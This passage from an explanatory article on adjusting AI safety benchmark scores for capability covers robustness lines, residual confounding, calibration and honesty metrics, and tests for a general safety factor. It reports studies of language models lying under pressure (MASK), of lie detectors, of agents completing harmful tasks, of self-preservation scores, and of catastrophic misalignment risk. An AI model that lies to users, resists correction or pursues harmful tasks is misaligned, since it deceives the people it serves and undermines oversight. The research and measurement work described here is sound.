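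For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data with a robustness treatment minus the same model's accuracy without it. A useful treatment should raise both effective and relative robustness. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from images altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among models with one common architecture, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning that the untreated models were on average more accurate on the shifted images.

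### What the measure revealed

Most robustness treatments left models on or near the line for ImageNetV2 and the other natural dataset shifts. Some had worked well on synthetic shifts, but those gains rarely carried over to natural ones. Among nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with a measure of resistance to attacks.

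Some links disappeared after the adjustment, but effective robustness to attacks was still correlated (0.84) with effective robustness to changes between neighbouring frames in one of the video sets. Both tests involve small changes to a picture, so a shared cause is plausible. Adjusting for ordinary accuracy can therefore help identify links that need another explanation.

Training on more varied data was the main exception to the general lack of progress, but it worked unevenly. Models trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, whereas one trained on 300 million images collected by Google scored 0.23 points below the line. The most accurate model in the study dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, extra data brought gains of up to 29.1 points. Quantity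 alone does not explain these gains, since training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet did not change effective robustness.

Miller and colleagues also found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on wildlife photographs but stayed on the usual one for satellite images. They suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps models handle different camera angles, which is useful for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images, since those are always taken from directly overhead.

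### Models trained on different data

CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, seemed to have unusually high effective robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this depended on the choice of ordinary test. They compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally had higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the order was mostly reversed when the test set was drawn from YFCC. Models do worse on an ordinary test that is unlike their training data, so the accuracy predicted for them under the shift is lower and they look more robust.

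Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each source of training data. On the logit scale, this replaces the line with a plane:

logit(shifted) = w₁ × logit(ordinary₁) + w₂ × logit(ordinary₂) + b

The average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, and that of models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The fit also improved, with R² rising from 0.216 to 0.982 for the comparison between ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R.

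The training data could still have made a difference, because at equal ImageNet accuracy the LAION models recognised sketches better than the ImageNet models did. The second test accounts for that advantage statistically, but someone choosing training data would want to keep it. The plane is more useful for comparing training methods, where the data are a confounder. It also requires a test set for each source of training data, which is impossible when developers keep their data private. Shi and colleagues add that it is unclear what the ordinary data would be for models altered after training, such as by averaging the weights of two versions.

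### Shifts with no line, a bent line or a falling one

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's slides ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

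The plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends because ImageNet-A's creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger models gained at least 8 points there for each extra point on ImageNet. Fitting a single straight line to all these models would give them effective robustness values that merely reflect the bend.

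Models with better ordinary accuracy can even have worse accuracy under a shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks on the tumour data, varying the random starting point and the length of training. Within most of the networks, versions that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. This trade-off was no longer visible when they pooled the networks and kept only versions trained for a fixed time. They also found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets.

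Teney and colleagues explain this with shortcuts. If cows usually stand on grass in the training pictures, a classifier that relies on grass will score well on similar pictures and badly on cows at the beach. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can also produce a negative relation.

Gains in effective robustness can also shrink as models improve. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models rose above the line early in fine-tuning and ended up back on it. Some of the shrinkage can come from the choice of units. In the worked example, the 6.5-point gain at 80% ordinary accuracy is a gap of 0.28 on the logit scale, but the same gap at 98% ordinary accuracy is only 1.2 points.

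### Whether a benchmark with a line tests robustness

A tight line may mean that a benchmark leaves out the failures it is meant to detect. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to diagnose collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, so the model could detect the tube instead of the disease. If patients at a second hospital have tubes just as often, the model will do well there too, and the test will not expose the shortcut.

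Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift does expose such shortcuts in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still have a line, so they call these datasets misspecified, meaning unsuited to testing whether models rely on shortcuts. The criticism is right for that purpose, but a benchmark with a line can still be useful to someone who only wants to know how well a model will handle next year's satellite images.

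A line can also come from averaging over different kinds of example. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which more accurate models did worse. They chose the images using one set of models and checked the result on another. In a collection of 71,433 chest X-rays, ordinary and shifted accuracy correlated at 0.86 overall, but at −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The positive relation on the remaining images must have been strong enough to hide the negative one.

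The search was designed to find negative correlations, so their size is more surprising than their existence. Two comparisons suggest that they are not just an artefact. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near 0, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. However, the effect was much weaker in some datasets. In one collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images.

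Average scores on safety benchmarks can hide opposite trends in the same way. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more accurate on BBQ questions when the text gave the answer, but less accurate when it did not. A line fitted to average accuracy would predict accuracy poorly for both kinds of question, and an adjusted score based on that line could hide growing reliance on stereotypes.

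### Building a capability-adjusted safety score

The same method can produce a capability-adjusted safety score, with a capability score in place of ordinary accuracy:

1. Express each model's safety result as a fraction p, with higher values meaning safer. A result of 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so add half a success and half a failure to the counts. For example, 200 refusals of 200 harmful requests become 200.5/201. On a multiple-choice test, first rescale the results so that guessing counts as 0.
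2. Compute a capability score c for each model from separate benchmarks that the safety property does not itself affect. A principal component has no upper limit, so it needs no logit.
3. Choose the baseline models before looking at their safety results. Ideally, they have had no special training for the property in question.
4. Fit logit(p) = a + b × c to the baseline models.
5. For the model under study, calculate the predicted result 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bc)) and subtract it from p. Record the gap on the logit scale as well, because it is easier to compare between strong and weak models.
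6. Report the adjusted score with its margin of error, the raw safety result and the capability score. If the aim is to judge a training method, also report how the raw result changed from the same model without that training.

Analysts should check the fitted line after step 4. *ODP-Bench* (2025) shows that a few outliers can produce a high R² without a real linear relation, and that R² is also high when the relation runs in the wrong direction. A rank correlation can reveal both problems, but not a bend in the relation. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-A, where a single straight line clearly does not fit. Analysts therefore also need to look at the plot. They should refit the line without each developer in turn, and separately for different kinds of question.

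Suppose that the baseline for a truthfulness test is logit(p) = 0.2 + 0.3c, where c is the capability score. A model with a capability score of 2 has a predicted result of 69%, and it scores exactly that. Its developer then trains it to be more truthful, but the training lowers its capability score to 1 and its truthfulness to 67%. The predicted result is now 62.2%, so the adjusted score rises from 0 to 4.8 points even though the model is 2 points less truthful. Effective and relative robustness differ in the same way, and this difference is why step 6 includes the raw results.

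An analyst who fits the baselines for two safety properties to the same models and correlates the logit gaps gets the two properties' partial correlation given capability. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies this idea to language models by removing the effect of ordinary performance from scores on several shifted tests before correlating them.

### What carries over to language models

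Some of the method also applies to safety scores. The logit scale is still useful because these scores often have a floor and a ceiling. Miller and colleagues' advice to plot new methods against existing models and report both raw scores also applies. The method should work best on safety benchmarks where scores rise smoothly with capability, such as TruthfulQA.

Even there, the fit is much looser than for images. The spread left around a line is √(1 − R²) times the original spread. For ImageNetV2, with an R² of 0.996, that is about 6%. For TruthfulQA, whose correlation with capability is 0.81, it would be about 59%, if the rank correlation is used as a rough guide to the fit of a line. A one-point gain could therefore stand out on ImageNetV2, but a language model would have to be much further from the baseline for the gap to be meaningful. In tests of whether models choose harmful tools,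 Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between safety and general quality. That accounts for 1% of the variance, so the adjusted scores would be almost the same as the raw ones.

The relation may also have a threshold. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested how well 21 language models could learn a task from examples in a prompt when an attacker had altered some of the text. Models with less than 70% accuracy on the unaltered task had almost no robustness, whatever their size. Above that level, robustness tended to increase with capacity. As on ImageNet-A, the analyst would need to fit a separate line for the models above the threshold.

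Other ways of adjusting for ordinary performance also contain implicit baselines. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measures the percentage of their undisturbed score that AI agents lose when something disturbs their work. This stops weak agents from looking robust because their scores have little room to fall, but it can favour stronger models. On the baseline line used earlier, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy loses 26% of its score and one with 90% loses only 15%, although neither has any effective robustness.

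Even so, *AgentPerturb* reports only a weak link between capability and robustness. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 were one point apart on a capability index, yet one had more than ten times the loss of the other on the same benchmark. The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost independent, so a baseline for one kind of disturbance may be useless for another.

The two fields also differ in more basic ways. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on the same task in both tests, so an ideal model would score equally well on both. A capability score and a refusal rate have no such point of equality, so the line can only describe the usual refusal rate at a given capability score. Miller and colleagues also showed that training an image classifier for longer moves it along the line, but a line drawn through language models from different developers need not describe how any one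 of them would change as it became more capable. Analysts could test this on several sizes of one model family trained in the same way.

The theory of Miller and colleagues also assumes that nobody chose the shift with the tested models in mind. Jailbreaks violate this assumption when attackers develop them against particular models. A model may then lie below the line because attackers spent more effort on it, so a fair comparison needs the same attack budget for every model.

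Finding standard models to set the baseline is perhaps the hardest part. Nearly every chat model has had some safety training, and base models have not learned to refuse, so they can't serve as a baseline for refusal. The baseline would then represent developers' usual practice, and a score of 0 would mean that a model is typical for its capability, not that it had no special safety training. Language models are also trained on different and often private data. A model trained heavily on conversation might score low on capability tests of mathematics and coding and so get an inflated adjusted safety score, much as CLIP models looked robust when ImageNet was the only ordinary test.

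The choice of baseline also affects whether adjusted scores can show progress. When an analyst fits the line to all current models, their logit gaps average exactly 0. If every developer made its next models twice as resistant to attacks, the refitted line would rise with them and the average gap would still be 0. To track progress over time, the analyst has to keep an old baseline, and can trust it only for capability levels that the old models reached.

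## Other ways to hold capability constant and the errors they leave

Effective robustness and partial correlations both remove capability statistically, so they are only as accurate as the capability score they use. Researchers don't need such a score if they compare safety methods on one fixed model or design a measure on which a model doesn't score better merely by being more capable. Each approach leaves its own errors, and all of them can give misleading results when a model is too weak to do harm.

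### An imperfect capability score

Suppose that robustness and truthfulness each correlate 0.8 with true capability and have no other link. They then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. The analyst can't observe true capability and uses a score that correlates 0.9 with it. If the errors in that score are unrelated to the two properties, each property correlates 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with the score, and the partial correlation is

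(0.64 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.1216 / 0.4816 ≈ 0.25

The correlation here should be 0 after controlling for capability. Because the score measures capability imperfectly, some correlation remains, which statisticians call residual confounding. The remaining correlation would be 0.15 if the score correlated 0.95 with true capability, and 0.39 if it correlated 0.8. Adding the score to a regression as a control variable leaves the same kind of bias.

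Testing more models doesn't help. With about 60 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.25 becomes statistically significant, so a bigger study would only make the analyst more confident in a synergy that doesn't exist.

The problem is worst for the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with capability. The measured capabilities correlations of TruthfulQA and ETHICS imply that capability alone would make the two benchmarks correlate at 0.67. But if the capability score correlates only 0.9 with true capability, the benchmarks' correlations with true capability are about 0.90 and 0.91, and capability alone would make them correlate at 0.82. An analyst who observed 0.82 and adjusted for the score would still report a partial correlation of 0.47. Two properties that each correlate at 0.34 with capability would correlate at only 0.12 because of it, even without any adjustment.

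Random error is probably a small part of the problem in *Safetywashing*. If all twelve capability benchmarks correlated at their average of 0.675, their composite would correlate about 0.98 with their common factor, and the leftover in the first example would be less than 0.07. A larger worry is that this common factor may differ from the capability that affects safety scores. Eight of the twelve are multiple-choice tests, and none of them involves using tools or carrying out long tasks.

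An analyst who knows how strongly the score correlates with true capability can correct for the score's error. Dividing 0.72 by 0.9 recovers the original 0.8, and the partial correlation becomes 0. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed figure. If the analyst believes the score correlates 0.85 with true capability when the real figure is 0.9, the corrected partial correlation is −0.27, which looks like a trade-off. It is safer to report results for a range of assumptions, and to treat a link as real only if it holds under all the plausible ones.

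### Small samples, narrow ranges and ceilings

Small samples make it hard to tell residual confounding from a real link or from chance. With the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, a partial correlation of 0.25 has a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.59. An analyst would need around 86 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3. Few studies have that many after accounting for similarities between models from the same developer.

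Restricting the sample to models of similar capability holds capability closer to constant, which lowers the correlation it produces. If the models in the first example varied only half as much in true capability, the correlation between robustness and truthfulness would fall from 0.64 to 0.31. But the capability score would also become less useful for distinguishing between the models, because its errors would stay the same size while the real differences shrank. Its correlation with true capability would drop from 0.9 to 0.72. Adjusting for the score would then leave a partial correlation of 0.18, removing less than half of the false link, compared with about 60% in the full sample.

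A capability test on which every model does well has the same defect in a more extreme form. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) measured the epistemic honesty of fourteen models and checked whether capability could explain the differences. The capability test had 259 questions about documents from which the researchers had earlier withheld a passage. They restored the passage for this test, so the models only had to find the answer and report it. No model made more than five mistakes, and the differences between models were no larger than expected by chance.

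Honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, a spread 26 times as wide as the spread in capability scores. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions correctly but came twelfth of the fourteen models on honesty. These results don't establish that honesty is independent of capability, and the researchers noted that a harder test might well correlate with honesty. They rightly declined to report the correlation, as their analysis plan required. The test shows that the less honest models could read the documents, but controlling for it would remove almost none of the effect of reasoning ability.

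A ceiling on a safety benchmark can hide a real synergy. When most models refuse 99% of harmful requests, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, which pulls the benchmark's correlations with other measures towards zero.

### Comparing methods on one model

A researcher can avoid estimating capability across models by applying two safety methods to copies of the same model. The copies share the same size, initial training and developer, so these can't explain a difference between them. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. Telling two Llama 2 chat models in the system prompt to be honest and truthful raised honesty scores by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training that pushed the models' internal activity towards the pattern produced by honest prompts raised scores by 6.6% and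 13.1%, respectively. Neither method made the models bigger or gave them new facts, so general capability is an unlikely explanation for the gains.

But starting from the same model doesn't guarantee equal capability at the end, because a safety method can change what a model can do. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, therefore measured capability and safety together. They fine-tuned four small chat models on ordinary tasks such as school maths, using two methods. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. SafeLoRA also compares the resulting changes with the direction in which the weights moved when the developer turned the base model into a chat model. Where the new changes differ too much from that direction, SafeLoRA projects them onto it. To measure safety, the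 researchers gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts and had another model, Llama Guard 3, label each answer safe or unsafe.

The LoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B got 68.5% of GSM8K maths problems right and gave unsafe answers to 6.9% of the harmful prompts. The safest SafeLoRA version gave unsafe answers to only 2.5%, but got just 49.7% of the maths right, a loss of nearly 19 points that the safety results alone would not show. The most accurate SafeLoRA version got 67.8% right with 3.2% unsafe answers, so it kept most of the safety gain and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy. The apparent trade-off between safety and capability came largely from which saved version of the model one picked.

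The choice of version can also favour one method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the most accurate LoRA version, so the fair comparison is with the most accurate SafeLoRA version. Using the safest SafeLoRA version favours SafeLoRA, because they chose that version for its safety and then compared the methods on safety. Across their 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was safer than LoRA in 11 and less safe in 5. It was less accurate than LoRA in 11 of the 16. For Qwen3 8B trained on science questions, it was less accurate than LoRA (75.9% against 77.7%) and gave more unsafe answers (9.7% against 5.7%).

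Another weakness of fixed-model comparisons is that researchers have to keep using them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues point out that early work on corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved towards tests whose scores correlate more closely with it. Once a benchmark becomes popular, a developer can raise its score most easily by using a stronger model, whatever the benchmark's creators intended. Ren and colleagues accept that fixed-model comparisons are common in some fields, but prefer measures that control for capability by design.

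### Splitting the Brier score

Calibration offers the clearest example of a control built into the measure. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, and a few lines of algebra separate them. Take a multiple-choice question and one of its options. Let q be the probability that the model gives to this option. Let p be the share of cases in which an option is correct among all those to which the model gives probability q. The model's error is 1 − q when the option is correct and q when it is wrong, so the average squared error is

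p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Averaging over all options and questions gives

Brier score = average of (q − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The second term, refinement, depends on how well the model's probabilities separate right options from wrong ones. It is 0 only if, for each probability the model assigns, the options that receive it are all right or all wrong. RMS calibration error, the metric that Ren and colleagues recommend, is the square root of the first term, calculated for the answer the model chooses.

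On a test with four options, suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated, is equally confident in all its answers and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three options. Its Brier score is then all refinement:

| Accuracy | Brier score with perfect calibration | Brier score if overconfident by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0.188 | 0.191 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.170 |
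| 70% | 0.120 | 0.123 |
| 90% | 0.047 | 0.050 |

Lower scores are better. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% lowers the score by 0.047, while correcting ten points of overconfidence lowers it by only 0.003. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence therefore scores far better than a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time.

This explains why Ren and colleagues found that Brier score tracked accuracy much more closely than RMS calibration error did on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Their chat models differed greatly in accuracy, and those differences changed the refinement term much more than differences in calibration changed the calibration term. Ranking the models by Brier score was therefore close to ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.955. RMS calibration error leaves out refinement, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.201.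 The correlations for Brier score and RMS calibration error were 0.986 and 0.025 for base models, and 0.985 and 0.152 for image classifiers. With 26 chat models, the confidence interval around 0.201 runs from about −0.20 to 0.55, so stronger models could still be moderately better calibrated.

The split also shows when the Brier score can be used to track changes in calibration. Some calibration methods only rescale a model's confidence, for instance by turning every 90% into 75% and every 80% into 68%. If different confidence levels stay different, the same answers remain grouped together, so refinement does not change and any change in the Brier score comes from calibration. If the method also changes the answers, refinement can change too, even though the model is the same.

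RMS calibration error does not measure refinement, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an error of 0, but its confidence does not help find the 30% of answers that are wrong. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without making the model any better at recognising its mistakes. Someone deciding which of the model's answers to check by hand would also need to know its refinement.

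### Separating honesty from accuracy

Truthfulness and honesty differ in a similar way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match its own beliefs. An agent with limited knowledge can be honest but will sometimes be wrong. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, an agent in a position to work out the answer will always guess correctly once its capability passes some threshold, after which its honest answers are also true. Truthfulness can therefore rise with capability while honesty stays the same, which fits the strong link between TruthfulQA scores and capability.

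MASK, the benchmark built by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, tests honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without it. The 1,500 examples each concern a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write publicity for a client whom the facts would embarrass. The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the results:

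- If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied.
- If the belief contradicts the facts, the model is inaccurate, whether or not it lied.

A model can be honest but wrong, or lie despite knowing the right answer. The researchers' definition of lying requires intent to deceive, which they try to build into the situations rather than test for. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic results in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's results 83.6% of the time.

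Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with the honesty score, which is the share of examples on which a model did not lie. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often. Measuring honesty separately from accuracy left it correlated with capability, but in the opposite direction from the one truthfulness scores suggest.

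Part of that negative correlation comes from how the score treats weak models. A model with no consistent belief has none to contradict, so the example counts in its favour. The table shows percentages for six models. The last column gives clearly honest responses as a share of all responses that were either clearly honest or lies.

| Model | Accuracy | Lied | Clearly honest | Evaded or had no belief | Honest share |
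|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 57.7 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 28.0 | 21.6 | 50.4 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6 | 44.9 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 64 |

The smallest Llama lied least of all the models tested, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it rarely gave an answer clear enough to classify as honest or a lie. About half of its clear answers were lies. Claude does better when models are scored by their share of honest answers, but that measure isn't neutral either, because it gives no credit to a model that evades the question to avoid lying.

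To address this difficulty, MASK repeated the analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief. Honesty still fell with compute, but the correlation was weaker. The correlation disappeared in a stricter version that ran each prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied even once. These results give good support to the claim that scale does not make these models more honest, but whether it makes them less honest depends on the scoring.

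Later work defines lying more narrowly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks a model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant and discards questions on which the answers do not match the facts. On the remaining questions, it then has the model play a character who contradicts the facts. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to be counted as lying. But fewer questions will remain for a weaker model, and they will probably be easier, so two models' results may not cover the same material.

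*Did you lie?* (2026) goes further and requires that the model know it is lying in the context where it lies, not just hold the contradictory belief in another context. The study tested four lie detectors, which try to identify lies from a model's responses or internal activity, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. If researchers used such a detector to score honesty, they would miss more of the lies told by weaker models, and those models would look more honest than they are.

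### Weak models that look safe

Both MASK's treatment of missing beliefs and WMDP's treatment of ignorance about weapons turn a lack of ability into a better safety score. The same thing happens when researchers count how many harmful tasks an AI agent completes, because an agent has to attempt the task and then succeed:

share completed = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a weak agent attempts 80% of harmful tasks and succeeds at 20% of those, while a strong agent attempts 30% and succeeds at 90%. The weak agent completes 16% of the tasks and the strong one 27%, so the weak agent looks safer although it is far more willing to do harm. With the strong agent's skill, the weak agent would complete 72%.

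If several benchmarks measure safety by whether models complete harmful tasks, weak models will do well on all of them and strong models badly, so the benchmarks will correlate even if willingness to do harm in one area is unrelated to willingness in another. A linear adjustment for capability won't fully correct this, because the weakest models all score close to 100% whatever they are willing to do, and differences in willingness only show once models can carry out the tasks.

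Recording attempts separately from successes solves much of the problem. Another option is to divide each agent's completion rate by its success rate on harmless tasks of equal difficulty. This recovers the 80% and the 30% in the example, but the result would be mostly noise for a model that completes only 2 of 100 harmless tasks. *PropensityBench* avoids the problem by giving agents easy-to-use tools.

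Incoherent text can also distort safety scores, sometimes by making a model look less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained their models on several tasks, some of which call for very short answers. In ARC, a set of school science questions, the answer is a single letter, and in BoolQ it is true or false. After this training, some models replied to harmful requests with a lone letter or word. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, but the researchers consider "safe" the more appropriate label because such replies don't help anyone do anything dangerous. For Qwen3 4B, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose from 27.0% before training on ARC to 48.7% in the most accurate version, and for Qwen3 8B it rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

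The loss of capability therefore looked like a loss of safety. With a judge that labelled meaningless replies safe, the same models might have seemed to become safer. Neither score would show whether the model would still refuse a harmful request if it could answer properly. Incoherence can also make a safety method look better than it is. SafeLoRA reduced the 48.7% to as little as 4.5%, but the researchers found that it also reduced incoherence on tasks of this kind, so some of the drop may reflect more readable answers.

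A capability score based on the training task would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the ARC questions rose from 78.2% to 86.9% after training. The model got better at science questions but worse at replying in sentences, and only the second change mattered for the safety test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of answers to safety prompts, which is how improbable the text is under another language model. They measured it with GPT-2, and for Qwen3 4B higher perplexity was associated with more answers being labelled unsafe. Perplexity should catch garbled text but could miss a fluent, irrelevant answer. They also recommend rewriting the safety test in the format of the training task, so that a model trained to answer with a letter can still be tested on whether it chooses harmful options.

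Comparing versions of one model holds a great deal constant, but coherence still affects the result, and the choice of prompts can determine whether training appears to have made the model safer. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, where incoherence was not the issue. Its share of unsafe answers ended up well below the original model's on one set of harmful prompts and above it on another.

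### Low risk because of limited capability

The same ambiguity affects judgements about the overall risk from an AI system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend). Its first claim is about what the models can do, namely that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which is about what the models would do, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

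METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it separates the effect of limited capabilities from that of safeguards and alignment training, which a single risk rating combines.

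If a model would succeed in only 1% of its attempts to cause a catastrophe, the chance that any one opportunity ends in catastrophe is at most 1%, even if the model always tries. A low risk estimate that rests on limited capability is therefore compatible with almost any degree of misalignment.

Such an estimate also has to be revised as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different danger, AI speeding up AI research, and draws on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that its argument about misalignment is limited partly because capabilities and behavioural tendencies could change suddenly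 with scale. A later model that is more capable than its predecessor but equally inclined to do harm poses more risk.

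## Whether a general safety factor remains once capability is removed

The adjustments described so far deal with one or two safety scores at a time. Applying them to many scores at once can test for a general safety factor, a hypothesised dimension on which some models are safer than others across the board for reasons other than capability. If it exists, a model that resists jailbreaks better than others of equal capability should also tend to be more truthful and less sycophantic.

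### What each view predicts

If safety benchmarks mainly measure capability, their scores should correlate only weakly after an analyst controls for it. Two tests of nearly the same thing might still correlate, but scores for truthfulness and for refusing harmful requests should not.

People who think capability brings real safety gains object to removing capability from the analysis, because they count the removed part as safety. They make no firm prediction about whether a general safety factor would remain, so finding none would not refute them.

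If developers' training choices explain the links between safety properties, a general safety factor should remain after capability is removed, because a developer that works hard on one safety property usually works on others too. But this factor should come mostly from differences between developers, so it should shrink when the analyst compares only models from the same developer. If it were as strong within developers as between them, that would be the best evidence of synergy available from finished models.

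### What a proper test requires

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Each score has a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the two. If a single factor links two scores, their correlation is the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

This product, a·b, is also the correlation to expect from capability alone. An analyst who runs a factor analysis on unadjusted safety scores may therefore mistake a capability factor for a safety factor. Kearns found a similar error in research on capabilities, where researchers using factor models mistook model size for an ability.

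To test properly for a general safety factor, the analyst first predicts every safety score from a capability score and keeps only the prediction errors. The analyst then runs the factor analysis on those errors and compares the result with random data, usually through Horn's parallel analysis. This method generates many tables of random numbers with as many models and tests as the real data. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue (the amount of variance it accounts for) is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables. The analyst then repeats the whole procedure comparing only models from the same developer, and again leaving out one developer at a time.

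The signs of the loadings matter as much as the size of the factor. If every measure is scored so that higher means safer, a general safety factor should load positively on all of them. If refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal load with opposite signs, the factor instead measures how strict or permissive a model is.

If the capability score is imperfect, a general safety factor can pass the parallel analysis even though it consists entirely of leftover capability. In the earlier example, a capability score that correlated 0.9 with true capability left a partial correlation of 0.25 between two properties linked only by capability. If eight properties were linked in the same way, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 7 × 0.25 = 2.75, or 34% of the variance. Random data on 130 models would seldom give a first eigenvalue above about 1.6, so this factor would pass.

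### The case for a general factor

None of the studies discussed here takes all these steps, but several take some. The best case for a general factor comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, many of which apply pressure over several messages. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, protecting privacy and accepting correction. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters in a sample of 50 scenarios.

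The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, compared with 5.34 for random data. Of the 37 behaviours, 36 loaded positively. The exception was self-preservation, whose loading of −0.11 is indistinguishable from zero with 24 models.

Petrova and Burden argue that the eigenvalue, an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours, and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 all point to one factor. Alpha measures how consistently a set of scores ranks the same test-takers. But these indicators are largely redundant. If every pair of behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54, alpha would be 0.98 and the first component would account for 55% of the variance.

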